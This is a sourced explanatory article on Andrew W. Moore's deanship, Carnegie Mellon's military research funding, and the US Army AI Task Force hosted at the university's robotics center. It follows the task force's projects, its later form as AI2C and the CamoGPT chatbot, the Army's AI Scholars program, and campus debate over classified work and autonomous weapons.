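# Andrew W. Moore and the US Army AI Task Force at Carnegie Mellon

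## Moore and Carnegie Mellon's defense research before 2018

In late 2018 the US Army placed the main office of its new Artificial Intelligence Task Force (the "Army task force") at a Carnegie Mellon University robotics center in Pittsburgh. The Army wanted a presence among civilian AI researchers, and Carnegie Mellon had many of them, along with a long record of building robots and software for the Pentagon. At the same time, Andrew W. Moore, dean of the university's School of Computer Science since 2014, was leaving to head AI for Google's cloud business. Moore had publicly supported cooperation between AI researchers and the military. Most of the ties that drew the Army to campus were older than his deanship, and other people handled several of the newer ones, though the timing might suggest that he brought the Army there or built those ties.

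Moore works on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. He earned his doctorate at Cambridge in 1991 and joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 1993. His research group, the Auton Lab, worked with government agencies and companies. His own projects included finding distant asteroids and using sales of over-the-counter medicine to detect a bioterrorist attack early. He left in 2006 to found Google's Pittsburgh engineering office and returned as dean in August 2014, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Google VP Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science*.

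Sources differ on when Moore left the deanship. He announced his departure on Tuesday, August 28, 2018, according to Aupperlee (2018) in *Andrew Moore to step down as dean*. It was to take effect at the end of the calendar year, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Moore Steps Down as Dean of CMU's School of Computer Science*. On October 2, however, the university named Tom Mitchell interim dean, and Spice (2018), in *Mitchell Named CMU's Interim Dean of School of Computer Science*, wrote that Moore would step down in November. Carnegie Mellon University (2019) later dated Mitchell's service from October. When the university announced the Army's choice on December 4, Nagel (2018), in *Army AI Task Force Selects Carnegie Mellon as New Hub*, quoted Mitchell as interim dean and did not mention Moore. Mitchell probably took over the office during the autumn while Moore's appointment ran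 on to December 31. On that timeline, Moore had no part in the public launch, but he may have had a hand in earlier talks, since the Army and the university must have needed some time to prepare the arrangement.

### Who answered to the dean

Two parts of Carnegie Mellon stood out in its military work, and only one of them lay within the School of Computer Science.

The National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) builds robots for government agencies and companies. It occupies an old foundry in the Lawrenceville neighborhood, about two miles from the main campus. Fourth Economy Consulting's *Robots in the Backyard* (2021), a study the university commissioned, places the center's work on NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness, which runs from an observed basic principle (1) to a finished system that works in the field (9). Most comparable institutions stay at steps 1 to 3, while NREC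 regularly tests prototypes well beyond that. NASA provided the seed money in the mid-1990s, which *Robots in the Backyard* puts at $2.5 million and the center's own *History of nrec* puts at $5 million. The first customers came from agriculture, mining and construction. Defense contracts followed around 2000, many of them from DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative research.

NREC is part of the university's Robotics Institute, which is part of the School of Computer Science. Martial Hebert had directed the institute since 2014, according to the institute's *Hebert Named Dean of Carnegie Mellon's Top-Ranked School of Computer Science*. Moore was therefore two levels above NREC's director on the organization chart.

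The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), which dates from 1984, is a federally funded research and development center. The government sponsors and pays for such centers to work on long-term public problems, and outside institutions run them, in this case Carnegie Mellon. In Moore's time, the office of the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics sponsored the SEI, and an Air Force center at Hanscom base in Massachusetts managed the contracts, according to Defense Industry Daily. The SEI had its own director and chief executive, Paul Nielsen, and was not a department of the computer science school. Lynch's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*, on the 2015 renewal, quotes the university's president, its provost and Nielsen but does not mention the dean of computer science. Both the SEI and NREC could take on classified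 research, which the university barred from its ordinary departments.

### Robots and contracts before 2014

Carnegie Mellon looked to the Pentagon from the start of its robotics program. In 1978 or early 1979, Richard Cyert, the university's president, learned from colleagues that a serious robotics effort would need five to ten faculty members and $2 million to $5 million a year. The Robotics Institute's *History of the Robotics Institute* recounts that he then went to the Pentagon with Raj Reddy, the computer scientist who would lead the new institute. Westinghouse Electric provided $3 million in seed funding and used the resulting technology in its own plants.

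The best-known military projects came in the 2000s. For the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, a Carnegie Mellon team converted a Humvee into a robot named Sandstorm. Breaking Defense's *Army AI Task Force Comes To Pittsburgh, c/o CMU* describes it as the most successful entry. In 2006 NREC produced Crusher, an autonomous ground vehicle meant to make Army troops safer. Moore left for Google that year. In 2007 a Carnegie Mellon team won DARPA's follow-up race, the Urban Challenge, with NREC contributing software engineering.

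Some of the vehicles were designed to fight. The defense company BAE Systems built an armed robotic vehicle for Future Combat Systems, a huge Army modernization program that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. Carnegie Mellon developed the navigation system and other key components but, as Breaking Defense notes, did not work on the armaments. NREC similarly worked on sensing, remote operation and autonomy for BAE's Black Knight, a 12-ton unmanned combat vehicle. The work on driving was separate from the work on weapons, but that separation is less comfortable as a moral boundary, since an unmanned gun platform is of little use until something can steer it.

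*Robots Rule at Carnegie Mellon* (Weber, 2011) reported that NREC's clients included the Army, the Marine Corps, NASA, Caterpillar, Deere and Shell. So three years before Moore became dean, the Army was already a customer of the center that later housed its task force.

*Whose drone is this?*, a 2018 investigation by the nonprofit Pittsburgh newsroom PublicSource, describes a path planner that NREC developed for Sea Hunter, an unmanned vessel for tracking submarines, under contract to the defense company Leidos. It also describes a sensor system that let a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot follow a human leader, and joint trials of an unmanned Black Hawk helicopter with a Carnegie Mellon ground vehicle. The article gives no dates for these projects, so they cannot count as evidence for or against growth under Moore.

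### The years of Moore's deanship

The largest military award of Moore's term was the 2015 renewal of the SEI contract. It was worth $732 million over five years, with a five-year option that raised the ceiling to $1.73 billion. Defense Daily's *Carnegie Mellon Wins $732 Million Contract To Continue Operating Software Engineering Institute* reports that the Air Force awarded it without competition. The arrangement was by then three decades old. In 2010, four years before Moore's return, the SEI had received a contract modification worth $995 million. The extension after he left allowed up to $2.7 billion over five years, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Contract Renewed by Department of Defense*.

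Other work began in 2017, when a Carnegie Mellon-led group of more than 220 partners won the competition for a national institute for advanced robotics in manufacturing. The Army directs the institute, whose main site is in Pittsburgh. DSIAC's *Carnegie Mellon Led Advanced Robotics Venture Receives 250 Million* reports that the Pentagon committed $80 million and the partners $173 million. It gives particular credit to a local charity, the Richard King Mellon Foundation, for helping to start the bid.

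In April 2018 Carnegie Mellon joined the Army Research Laboratory's Open Campus program, under which Army and university scientists work in each other's facilities. The first projects concerned manufacturing, with machine learning and autonomy planned for later. James Garrett, the dean of engineering, hosted the ceremony with the laboratory's director (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon Joins Army Research Laboratory's Open Campus Initiative*, 2018). Within the year the collaboration led to a $72 million research agreement, according to the U.S. Army's *Battlefield artificial intelligence gets $72M Army investment* (2018). On July 31 the Navy's research offices signed an education partnership with the university that gave AI a prominent place. Parry's report on the partnership, *Navy, Carnegie Mellon Enter Education Partnership* (2018), does not mention Moore either.

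PublicSource found that Carnegie Mellon was one of five partners developing tactics for infantry units that would operate with swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots. In 2017, three Carnegie Mellon researchers published a paper, partly funded by the Air Force, about "mole" drones that infiltrate a swarm and subvert it. In 2016, the Pentagon awarded $8.9 million to Marios Savvides, who directs a biometrics center at the university, for surveillance and identification technology.

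The spending figures do not show a boom, though a list like this can suggest one. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Quality Control Review of the PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP FY 2014 Single Audit* (2015) provides the best baseline. Carnegie Mellon spent $187.2 million on Defense Department awards, or 58 percent of its federal research spending, in the year to June 2014, which ended just before Moore took office. PublicSource, using the university's own reports, found that it spent $182 million in direct Pentagon funding in fiscal 2016 and $17 million in pass-through money, which comes by way of another institution. In fiscal 2017, it spent $172 million in direct funding and $22 million in pass-through money.

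This report has no comparable totals for fiscal 2015, 2018 or 2019. Government Contracts Won, a website that compiles federal data, provides a partial substitute. Its figures cover new defense contracts but not grants, so they are a narrower measure than spending.

| Year | Spent on Pentagon awards ($ million) | New defense contracts, SEI address ($ million) | New defense contracts, main campus ($ million) |
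|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 187.2 | – | – |
| 2015 | – | – | 46.7 |
| 2016 | 199 | – | 9.1 |
| 2017 | 194 | 150.3 | 13.5 |
| 2018 | – | 129.1 | 8.3 |
| 2019 | – | 138.1 | 11.9 |
| 2020 | – | 137.1 | 26.4 |
| 2023 | 250.9 | – | – |

Total spending in fiscal 2017 was about 4 percent above the level Moore inherited, before inflation. The inspector general does not specify whether the 2014 figure covers direct awards only. If it does, direct spending fell. The contract figures show no surge in his last year. The main-campus column, from the matching Government Contracts Won page, spikes in 2015, but contract totals are uneven from year to year, so one year means little. The clear increase came later, when the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2024) put the 2023 figure at $250.9 million, a third more than in 2014, though inflation accounts for most of the difference.

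The table also shows that contracts at the SEI's address were worth roughly ten times those at the main campus in most years. A later PublicSource analysis found that more than $1 billion of about $1.1 billion in active defense contracts funded the SEI. The gap narrows when research grants are included. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* puts the university's own Pentagon-funded research, without the SEI, at $90.1 million in fiscal 2020. Still, much of what people meant by "Carnegie Mellon's military funding" was outside the computer science dean's control.

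NREC, which was part of Moore's school, had a difficult few years under him. In 2015 many employees left, several of them to help set up Uber's self-driving car operation in Pittsburgh, and the center's budget fell. The budget reached new highs only by fiscal 2020, after Moore had left and the Army task force had moved in.

When Moore resigned, Carnegie Mellon credited him mostly with academic achievements. The entering undergraduate class in computer science grew from 139 to 211 in his four years, and women reached parity with men. The school added an undergraduate degree in AI, and Moore set up a university-wide AI initiative with more than 200 faculty members. The university's farewell notice also mentioned that he testified before Congress and consulted regularly with government and industry leaders, but it named no defense agreement. This omission is only weak evidence that he had no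 part in one, because a farewell notice is unlikely to cover contract negotiations and a dean can make introductions without signing anything. There is better evidence that Moore contributed indirectly, by helping to build up the school that made Carnegie Mellon attractive to the Army. When Nagel set out the university's strengths for the Army task force, they included the new AI degree and the top-ranked graduate program in AI.

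### Project Maven and the Google protest

Such ties were in the news that year because of a dispute at Google over Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone footage and other surveillance data using AI. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees protested and petitioned against their company's work on the project, and in June Google decided not to renew its contract. PublicSource found two connections to Pittsburgh. The SEI was using machine learning to turn long drone videos into searchable summaries, work it compared to Maven in its own materials, and a Defense Department spokesperson, Maj. Audricia Harris, confirmed that the project sought advice from leading academic AI institutions, including Carnegie Mellon. Harris did not specify who gave the advice or what it concerned. Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which processes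 battlefield imagery and video for commanders. By August 2026 the Army was bringing it into its staff college so that captains and majors could learn to use it, according to AFCEA's *Army Progressing on AI Systems for Modernization* (2026). Google's withdrawal made a willing university more valuable to the Army in 2018. Breaking Defense pointed out that Carnegie Mellon could connect the Army to a civilian research world in which major companies were refusing to work with the military directly.

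## How the Army task force was set up and what it did

The Army was already planning an AI unit in the summer of 2018, when Google gave up its Maven contract. That August, Lt. Gen. Bruce Crawford, the Army's chief information officer, told a conference in Augusta, Georgia, that the Army might create an AI task force within 90 days, according to AFCEA's *Army Considering Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. Crawford linked the idea to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, an office the Pentagon was creating to coordinate AI work across the armed services. Army Secretary Mark Esper signed the directive creating the task force on October 2, Inside Defense reported.

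The new unit belonged to Army Futures Command, the modernization headquarters the Army had just opened in Austin, Texas. A slide presentation by Colonel Doug Matty, who ran the Pittsburgh office, lists six duties, none of which strictly required a university campus (Matty, 2020). The Army task force was to find the Army's existing machine-learning projects, work out how to scale them up, review policies that got in the way, build a test bed, plan how to develop skilled people, and support the joint center's projects.

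Gen. John Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, announced the Pittsburgh location at a conference in Detroit in late November, and Carnegie Mellon issued a statement on December 4. Breaking Defense reported that the deputy director was already working at NREC when Murray spoke. The Army and Carnegie Mellon had therefore settled the arrangement before Moore's appointment ended.

The Army formally activated the task force at NREC on February 1, 2019. Esper, Murray and Senator Robert Casey of Pennsylvania attended, according to NDIA's *Artificial intelligence’s birthplace hosts activation of Army task force*. The Army also invited representatives of nearly a dozen other universities, including MIT, Georgia Tech and the University of Southern California, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Hosts Activation of U.S. Army AI Task Force* (2019).

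### A small office and a network

Brig. Gen. Matthew Easley, the director, told Breaking Defense that he expected a staff of fewer than 20, about two-thirds in uniform and one-third government civilians. Easley would work in the Washington area, close to the Pentagon's leaders, and his deputy would run the main office in Pittsburgh. In March 2019, the planned size was about 16 and half of the posts were filled, according to *Army leaders discuss benefits, challenges with AI systems* (Kimmons, 2019). *AI Task Force taking giant leaps forward* (Sheftick, 2019) reported five officers and two Army employees at NREC that October.

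Carnegie Mellon supplied five more people, called the AI Hub, who worked directly with the Army staff and looked for partners at other universities and in industry. This brought the permanent staff on university property to about a dozen. Josh Cauvel, the hub's program manager, explained part of the job to Sheftick: "Army language doesn't always translate into academic." Army officials also used "AI Hub" for the whole network of partners, which makes the hub sound much larger than it was.

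Easley wanted the Army to concentrate its money on a few universities rather than continue its habit of spreading small amounts across many. Breaking Defense pointed out that he had not addressed one obstacle, the preference of members of Congress for spreading federal research money around the country. By October 2019, however, nine universities had formal agreements with the task force, and others collaborated informally. An Army contracting specialist in Pittsburgh drew up these agreements and also approached small companies and startup incubators, which the Army had tended to neglect in favor of its large contractors.

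Army officials gave practical reasons for choosing Carnegie Mellon. Matty told Sheftick that the Army could build on the university's existing relationships with the Pentagon through the Army Research Laboratory. One of these was the Open Campus partnership. NREC also had hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment, according to The Washington Times (2019), and the Army did not want to lose time putting up its own building. NREC's engineers had spent years combining cameras, laser scanners and computers on robots, and the Army could reuse that work.

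### The money

On March 11, 2019, the Army Research Laboratory and the university announced the five-year, $72 million agreement that had grown out of Open Campus. Carnegie Mellon would lead a consortium of universities. The money would pay for fundamental research on subjects such as making sense of sensor data and deploying autonomous systems, and the researchers could publish their work. The agreement also provided the initial funding for the Army task force, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2019).

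The $72 million averages $14.4 million a year over five years, equal to about 7 percent of the $194 million Carnegie Mellon spent on Pentagon awards in fiscal 2017. The university kept less than that because it had to share the money with its partners.

In April 2020 Army Futures Command added its own five-year contract. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Selected by U.S. Army to Lead Artificial Intelligence Innovation Framework* (2020) gives no dollar figure, so the full cost of the partnership is unclear. Under the contract, the university would build prototypes as well as do research, and would work with companies and other universities to get the results into use across the Army. This went beyond publishable science, although NREC had done that kind of applied work for two decades.

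### What the software was for

The university named three early priorities in its announcements of December 2018 and February 2019: maintenance and logistics, situational awareness, and humanitarian assistance and disaster relief. Matty's slides list a different set: intelligence support for long-range weapons, predictive maintenance, threat recognition for combat vehicles, and personnel management. Disaster relief is missing from the slides, and none of the projects that Army officials described to reporters in 2019 was mainly about it.

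The Army task force's earliest project, with the Army Analytics Group, dealt with security clearances. The task force fed personnel data into machine-learning tools that looked for signs of risk and passed them to the adjudicators who grant or refuse clearances. Easley told Kimmons that this would let adjudicators decide much faster. Adjudicators still made the decisions, though the software would influence which parts of a person's record they noticed.

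Maj. Kevin Goulding, who had a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon, worked on officer assignments. His program used data on soldiers' education and experience to draft a plan matching people to posts. Branch managers, who handle officers' careers, would then make the actual assignments. Goulding told Sheftick that the program would not replace them and that he was mostly adapting known algorithms, "not making new math."

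The helicopter maintenance project used data from sensors on the H-60 Black Hawk. The Army had spent about 15 years on maintenance guided by an aircraft's actual condition, and the new models were meant to forecast further ahead and in more detail, first for the fleet and eventually for each aircraft. In Fox News' *Army details mission of AI task force*, Matty said the models would produce recommendations that would also help the supply system have the right parts ready. Flight crews would receive alerts when maintenance was due.

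The combat-vehicle project was closer to fighting. The Army was developing new vehicles, some of which could run without a crew, and wanted their cameras and other sensors to recognize enemy equipment. Matty expected an integrated sensor package by about January 2020. According to his slides, the aim was to add threat detection to autonomous driving and reduce the mental load on soldiers. He called it "AI-aided" recognition, which implies that a person would still judge the threat. Carnegie Mellon's earlier work on armed vehicles had been limited to navigation, while BAE handled the weapons, but software that points out possible targets is harder to separate from the use of weapons.

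The Army task force was also building COEUS, a common software platform that would save each project from having to build the same tools again. It would store and clean raw sensor data, then train models on that data for soldiers to use in finished applications.

Some of the Army task force's ambitions were far ahead of its work. In September 2019 it told The Washington Times that fully automated medical evacuation aircraft could enter service in as little as five years, but the product its successor deployed in 2024 was a chatbot.

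### The project linked to Maven

Tunnard reported in *CMU quietly hosts Project Maven offshoot through Army AI Task Force* in September 2019 that Army staff at NREC were developing software related to Project Maven, which Google's employees had protested. The report came from WESA, a Pittsburgh public radio station that receives funding from Carnegie Mellon.

The software was meant to identify targets and objects of interest in data from drones, other overhead sources and the ground. It would inform commanders but not make decisions for them. Matty told Tunnard that commanders could use the results to find and engage targets, carry out surveillance, or assess where things were. He also said the system would let the Army "generate effects without kinetic mechanisms," that is, without physical force. This is hard to reconcile with the directive behind the project, which called for better long-range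 precision fires, the Army's term for artillery, rockets and missiles that strike distant targets.

According to Tunnard, the university took up the Maven-related work without any notice or publications. The Army had been somewhat more open. In March 2019, after a panel discussion at a conference in Virginia, Easley described an algorithm that would scan imagery for military objects, such as tanks belonging to "near-peer competitors", and compared it to the way a phone camera finds faces. This was very probably the same project, since both accounts place it second, after the one on security clearances. Kimmons, who reported Easley's remarks for the Army's news service, did not mention Maven. Readers of Army news could therefore have learned about the imagery work, but its connection to Maven, which mattered most to critics, did not become public until the autumn.

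Matty, the task force's deputy director, told Fox News that his team wanted to help the long-range fires program with "advanced capabilities like those developed in support of project MAVEN." This sounds more like borrowing technology than taking part in Maven, so "offshoot" may be too strong a word. But Matty also said that Maven supported intelligence operations, while the Pittsburgh project was meant to extend the area over which the Army could fight. Drone footage and commercial satellite images would help soldiers find targets quickly. By his account, then, the Army task force was working closer to the use of weapons than Maven, from which Google had withdrawn.

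The assurance that commanders would decide also depends on the quality of the information they receive. Easley acknowledged in March that many people want a definite answer from such a system, when it may identify an object with only 80 percent confidence. He said that enemies could feed it false information and that the Army would have to train operators to interpret the results. This is harder when decisions must be made quickly, and Edward Geist, a RAND Corporation researcher quoted by Tunnard, worried that constant AI warnings could convince militaries that "they're going to lose if they hesitate."

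### From task force to AI2C

The unit still used its original name in October 2020. A year later it was called the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C), according to Park (2021) in *Army's Pittsburgh-based center accelerates development of AI applications*. It remained at Carnegie Mellon and under Army Futures Command. It advised the teams running the Army's main modernization programs, and in one case it turned a concept into a working system in ten months, in time for Project Convergence 2020, a large Army experiment.

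Education became a larger part of the Army task force's work. In July 2020 it welcomed the first AI Scholars, 20 officers and 5 civilians who were to start two-year master's degrees at Carnegie Mellon that August, according to Army Futures Command's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Welcomes Inaugural Class of AI Scholars* (2020). Some studied in the School of Computer Science and others in the university's school of information systems and public policy. All 25 had graduated by September 2022, when the Army also honored 16 graduates of a one-year course for AI technicians. Graduates of both programs had to work for AI2C in Pittsburgh for two to three years, according to Chapman's *AFC recognizes Army AI Scholar and Technician Program graduates* (2022).

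AI Scholars later built the center's most widely used product, a chatbot called CamoGPT. Development began in autumn 2023, and the first version appeared the following spring. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and a team of three service members and five contractors, according to Comanse (2025) in *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*. The team used open language models from Meta, Google and Mistral rather than training its own. It hosted them on the military's classified and unclassified networks, where soldiers could use them with material they could not put into a public chatbot. The Marine Corps also authorized CamoGPT for its own members, warning in *COMMUNICATING THE AVAILABILITY OF AUTHORIZED NIPR AND SIPR LLM CAPABILITIES* that answers could be "misleading, inaccurate, or entirely incorrect."

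The team hoped to turn CamoGPT into a program of record, which would have given it a stable place in the Army's budget, but larger systems overtook it. In 2025 the Army opened a separate workspace offering commercial models and returned CamoGPT to research and development, where it is used to test AI agents and other new tools, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million personnel. Its first supplier was Google Cloud, the business Moore had left Carnegie Mellon to join. In 2018 the Army had needed a way around Google's reluctance to do military work.

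By then, AI2C's parent command no longer existed. The Army deactivated Army Futures Command on October 2, 2025, seven years after Esper signed the directive on the task force, and merged it with the Army's training headquarters to form the Transformation and Training Command (Breaking Defense, 2025). AI2C is now part of the Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), the Army's science and engineering organization, which belongs to a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. DEVCOM describes the center's work as training, software products and the integration of AI into Army operations. It names no director for the center, but it lists a leadership course at Carnegie Mellon among the center's responsibilities, so the tie to the university has outlasted Army Futures Command.

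### The scholars' careers

Army officials say they need more people with these skills. Demand "far exceeds" supply, according to FedTech's (2025) summary of the view of Joseph Welch, a senior civilian at Army Futures Command. In January 2026, Capt. Nathaniel Fairbank argued in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, that the Army was driving away the people it had trained. Fairbank, who belonged to the second class of AI Scholars and built CamoGPT at AI2C, knows the program firsthand and supports it, but he also has a personal interest in how the Army treats its graduates.

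Fairbank reports that the Army promoted only four of the first seven eligible scholars to major on time, or 57 percent, compared with more than 80 percent of captains in general. The Army had spent over $350,000 on each scholar, including their pay while in school. But seven is a very small group. If each officer had an 80 percent chance of promotion, four or fewer would be promoted about 15 percent of the time. The figure alone therefore cannot establish Fairbank's claim that the result is "not a statistical anomaly."

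Fairbank's account of the career timeline is more persuasive. A promotion board considers captains about four and a half years after they reach that rank. By then they are expected to have completed a six-month military course and at least a year in a "key developmental" job, such as commanding a company. The scholars program takes another four years, two at university and two at AI2C. Together these take at least five and a half years. An officer who enters the program as a lieutenant can complete some of it before becoming a captain, but would need to start at least a year before that promotion to fit everything in, with no allowance for moves or waiting for a suitable job. Career managers suggest changing fields or deferring promotion, both of which Fairbank regards as penalties that the Army does not disclose to applicants.

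The rating rules add to the problem. Promotion to major typically requires at least three "Most Qualified" evaluations, and a senior officer may give that rating to no more than half of the people they rate. Graduates of most other Army scholarship programs go to different units, where they may be the only such officer. AI Scholars all go to AI2C and compete with one another, so around half of a highly selected group must receive the lower rating. They also arrive with two unrated years from graduate school, so a lower rating at AI2C may be the first thing a promotion board sees. This rating problem would exist regardless of what happened to the first seven officers, although how severely boards treat the lower rating is Fairbank's own judgment.

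Fairbank blames neglect as well as design. AI2C had gone more than a year without a permanent director, and the post for a lieutenant colonel to look after the scholars' careers had been empty for a year. Recruiting was also difficult. The Army nominated 20 candidates for Fairbank's class, and Carnegie Mellon rejected 12 as academically too weak.

On October 31, 2025, the Army created a career field for AI and machine-learning officers, known as 49B, and it took the first applications in January and February 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025). Selected officers receive graduate-level training and then build and maintain AI systems, according to the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers* (2025). Fairbank welcomed the new field but did not want every scholar moved into it. At AI2C, he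 wrote, infantry officers had built the best tools for the infantry because they knew the problems firsthand. He preferred the approach of the logistics branch, which had begun to count data jobs as key developmental posts and had already attracted two scholars from other branches. He also proposed letting officers take the military course before or during graduate school and leave AI2C after one year, as he had done.

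Thirteen more scholars were due to go before a promotion board on January 21, 2026, a larger test than the first group of seven. The scholars' service obligations begin to expire in 2027, when they would still be eight to ten years short of a military pension. Graduates of one of the Carnegie Mellon programs they attend had a median starting salary of $150,000 in 2024, before bonuses and stock.

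## Objections on campus and the university's answers

Organized opposition to military research at Carnegie Mellon was small and began before the Army announced that its AI task force was coming to Pittsburgh. In April 2018, about 50 students rallied on campus against gun violence and "state violence." Calvin Pollak, a doctoral student in rhetoric, attacked the university's defense work at the rally, according to PublicSource. Pollak was a leading voice in Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a student group named after the 1960s movement. That September, about 10 members handed out fliers at a campus conference where Lockheed Martin and another military contractor were recruiting, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Some students, faculty remain uneasy about CMU's Army AI Task Force* (2019). SDS's main response to the task force was an opinion piece in The Tartan, the student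 newspaper, in early 2019. There appears to be no survey of campus opinion, so it is unknown how many students and faculty agreed with SDS.

The arguments predated the task force. David Meieran, an antiwar activist who had left the university's graduate program in philosophy, said in Democracy Now!'s *Carnegie Military University* (2004) that thousands of people had gathered outside the SEI in January 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. His campaign wanted the university to disclose all its military ties. In 2007 two students wrote an editorial in The Tartan against "killer robots." Pollak took up their argument in *Killer Robots Cast Long Shadows Over Academe* (2017).

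### Who agreed to it

SDS complained that Farnam Jahanian, the university's president, had committed Carnegie Mellon to the Army task force without asking students, faculty or staff. Robert Strauss, a professor of economics and public policy, made the same complaint on behalf of the faculty. He told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that he knew of no internal discussion beforehand and saw an "accelerating decline" in the faculty's role in governing the university.

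Jahanian replied that faculty members choose their own research and can stay out of work that troubles them. Michael McQuade, the vice president for research, said that both faculty and students had "flexibility" over whether to take part. In 2024, a university spokesman, Peter Kerwin, gave much the same answer about faculty.

This answer addresses compulsion, but Strauss and SDS were asking who decides what the university hosts. Declining Army work gives a professor no more say over the Army's presence. None of the officials claimed to have consulted anyone. In their defense, universities rarely put research contracts to a vote, and NREC had worked for the Army for years. But an Army office with its own staff on university property is a bigger step than another contract, and the administration could have asked the Faculty Senate for its view without giving it a veto.

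The freedom to refuse also has practical limits. Illah Nourbakhsh, a robotics professor who takes no military money, told PublicSource that many colleagues cannot do the same because they have to raise their own research funds. Graduate students may have even less choice if their adviser's grants pay for their work. People can only refuse if they know who is paying, and Meieran claimed in 2004 that students joined psychology experiments, and programmers took campus jobs, without knowing that the military was funding the work.

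### What the university keeps secret

Carnegie Mellon University's *Policy on Restricted Research* confines all classified research to "semi-autonomous units" with no ties to an academic department. The same rule applies to any other project whose sponsor requires a delay of more than six months before publication. The published text has an issue date of September 14, 1988, and lists no revisions.

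It is unclear whether NREC is one of these units. PublicSource listed it with the SEI and the Mellon Institute in 2018, but the policy names only the other two. The president can designate more units after consulting the University Research Council and the Faculty Senate, so NREC may have gained this status without anyone updating the text. But NREC belongs to the Robotics Institute, which awards doctorates, so it hardly fits the description of a unit separate from academic departments.

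At the activation ceremony in February 2019, Jahanian described the university's long record of Pentagon research as unclassified work in the public domain, with civilian as well as military uses. This fairly describes what the policy requires of ordinary departments, but it is wrong for the university as a whole, because much of the SEI's work is classified and the SEI receives most of the defense contract money. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette paraphrased Jahanian instead of quoting him, so he may have been speaking more narrowly.

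McQuade was more cautious, saying that he expected the Army task force's "initial projects" to be unclassified, with findings open to scientists and the public, and that the immediate focus was on maintenance and logistics. He left open whether later projects would be classified. By September the Army's staff at NREC were also developing the Maven-linked imagery software, about which the university had published nothing. The public therefore could not study this work in the way McQuade had described, although that does not prove it was classified. The policy may not have applied to the work, since it regulates the university's own units and researchers and does not mention military offices on university property.

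The policy places real limits on university researchers. Students cannot earn academic credit for work while it remains restricted, and the university must warn them of this in writing. Faculty can take part only as consultants or on leave from their departments, and the work does not count toward promotion until it is released. The research council must review every restricted contract each year, including its sponsor and value, and report to the Faculty Senate and the Student Senate on the overall impact. If the council still produces these reports, they would meet part of SDS's demand for openness, though only for restricted projects. Under the policy, classified projects are expected to remain a "small fraction" of the research in any unit, which is hard to reconcile with accounts of the SEI.

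Strauss said classified defense research was not part of Carnegie Mellon's culture when he joined the university in 1979, and he saw the Army task force as a break with that culture. But the university had formal provisions for such research by 1988, so the change he regretted dated back at least three decades.

SDS also wanted someone to judge whether military research was morally right. In April 2018 Pollak and another member, Shori Sims, met Gary Fedder, then vice provost for research. They came away believing that Fedder's office checked only whether classified research took place where the rules allowed it, not whether the work was moral. This is the students' account, and Fedder did not respond to PublicSource's requests for comment.

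### Autonomous weapons

Reporters at the activation asked about weapons that could select and attack targets without a human decision. Jahanian, Army Secretary Mark Esper and Gen. John Murray all declined to endorse a full ban, according to NEXTpittsburgh. At United Nations talks in Geneva a few months earlier, most member states had proposed starting work on a treaty, but the United States, Russia and three other countries had blocked the proposal.

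Esper doubted that a treaty would work because many countries would build such weapons anyway. That is a good reason to prepare defenses but a weaker one for rejecting a ban, since a treaty can restrain some governments even if others ignore it. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson for the coalition seeking a ban, compared the proposal to existing agreements on landmines and chemical weapons. She argued that removing human control risks tragic mistakes and makes it unclear who is responsible for them.

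The officials also described how AI could save lives. Esper recalled that soldiers had died on routine supply runs between Kuwait City and Baghdad, and said that AI could lead convoys with fewer people in the vehicles. Jahanian mentioned robots that search rubble for survivors and software that helps diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (Linder, 2019, *To prepare for the future battlefield*). These are good reasons for the Army to use AI, but they are not arguments against a ban, which could still allow AI-led convoys and rescue robots.

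Critics objected even to the argument that unmanned machines would protect soldiers. Pollak had written that such machines let officials and citizens dissociate themselves from the killing done in their name, and Meieran had called the result "sanitized warfare." They feared that a government would go to war more easily if it risked fewer of its own troops. This is a serious possibility, but neither side offered evidence about whether it happens, and the danger to the soldiers in Esper's convoys was more certain.

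Murray gave an example closer to combat, suggesting that facial recognition could help soldiers identify enemies in ordinary clothes and so choose targets more precisely. A person would still be in charge of the attack, but a false match could lead soldiers to kill a civilian.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, gave the Army qualified support in WESA's *CMU, U.S. Army Partner To Create AI For Future Wars*. He said that any country wanting an adequate defense would have to invest in AI, and compared going without it to riding a horse into a World War II battle against airplanes. He also warned of a "flash war," in which opposing algorithms react to each other and escalate a crisis faster than people can respond. Scharre guessed that 99.9 percent of military uses of AI would raise no difficult questions. Even if he was right, that percentage is a poor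 measure of danger, because a single faulty targeting system could do more harm than a large number of routine uses such as inventory programs.

### The request for an ethics committee

Reporters also asked Jahanian whether the university had set up an ethics committee before it partnered with the Army. He did not answer directly, but said that having the task force on campus would allow discussions about the ethics of AI in military and civilian settings. Murray and Esper likewise promised many more ethical discussions before fully autonomous weapons became part of the task force's plans, according to *How CMU is preparing for the battleground of the future* (Mericle, 2019).

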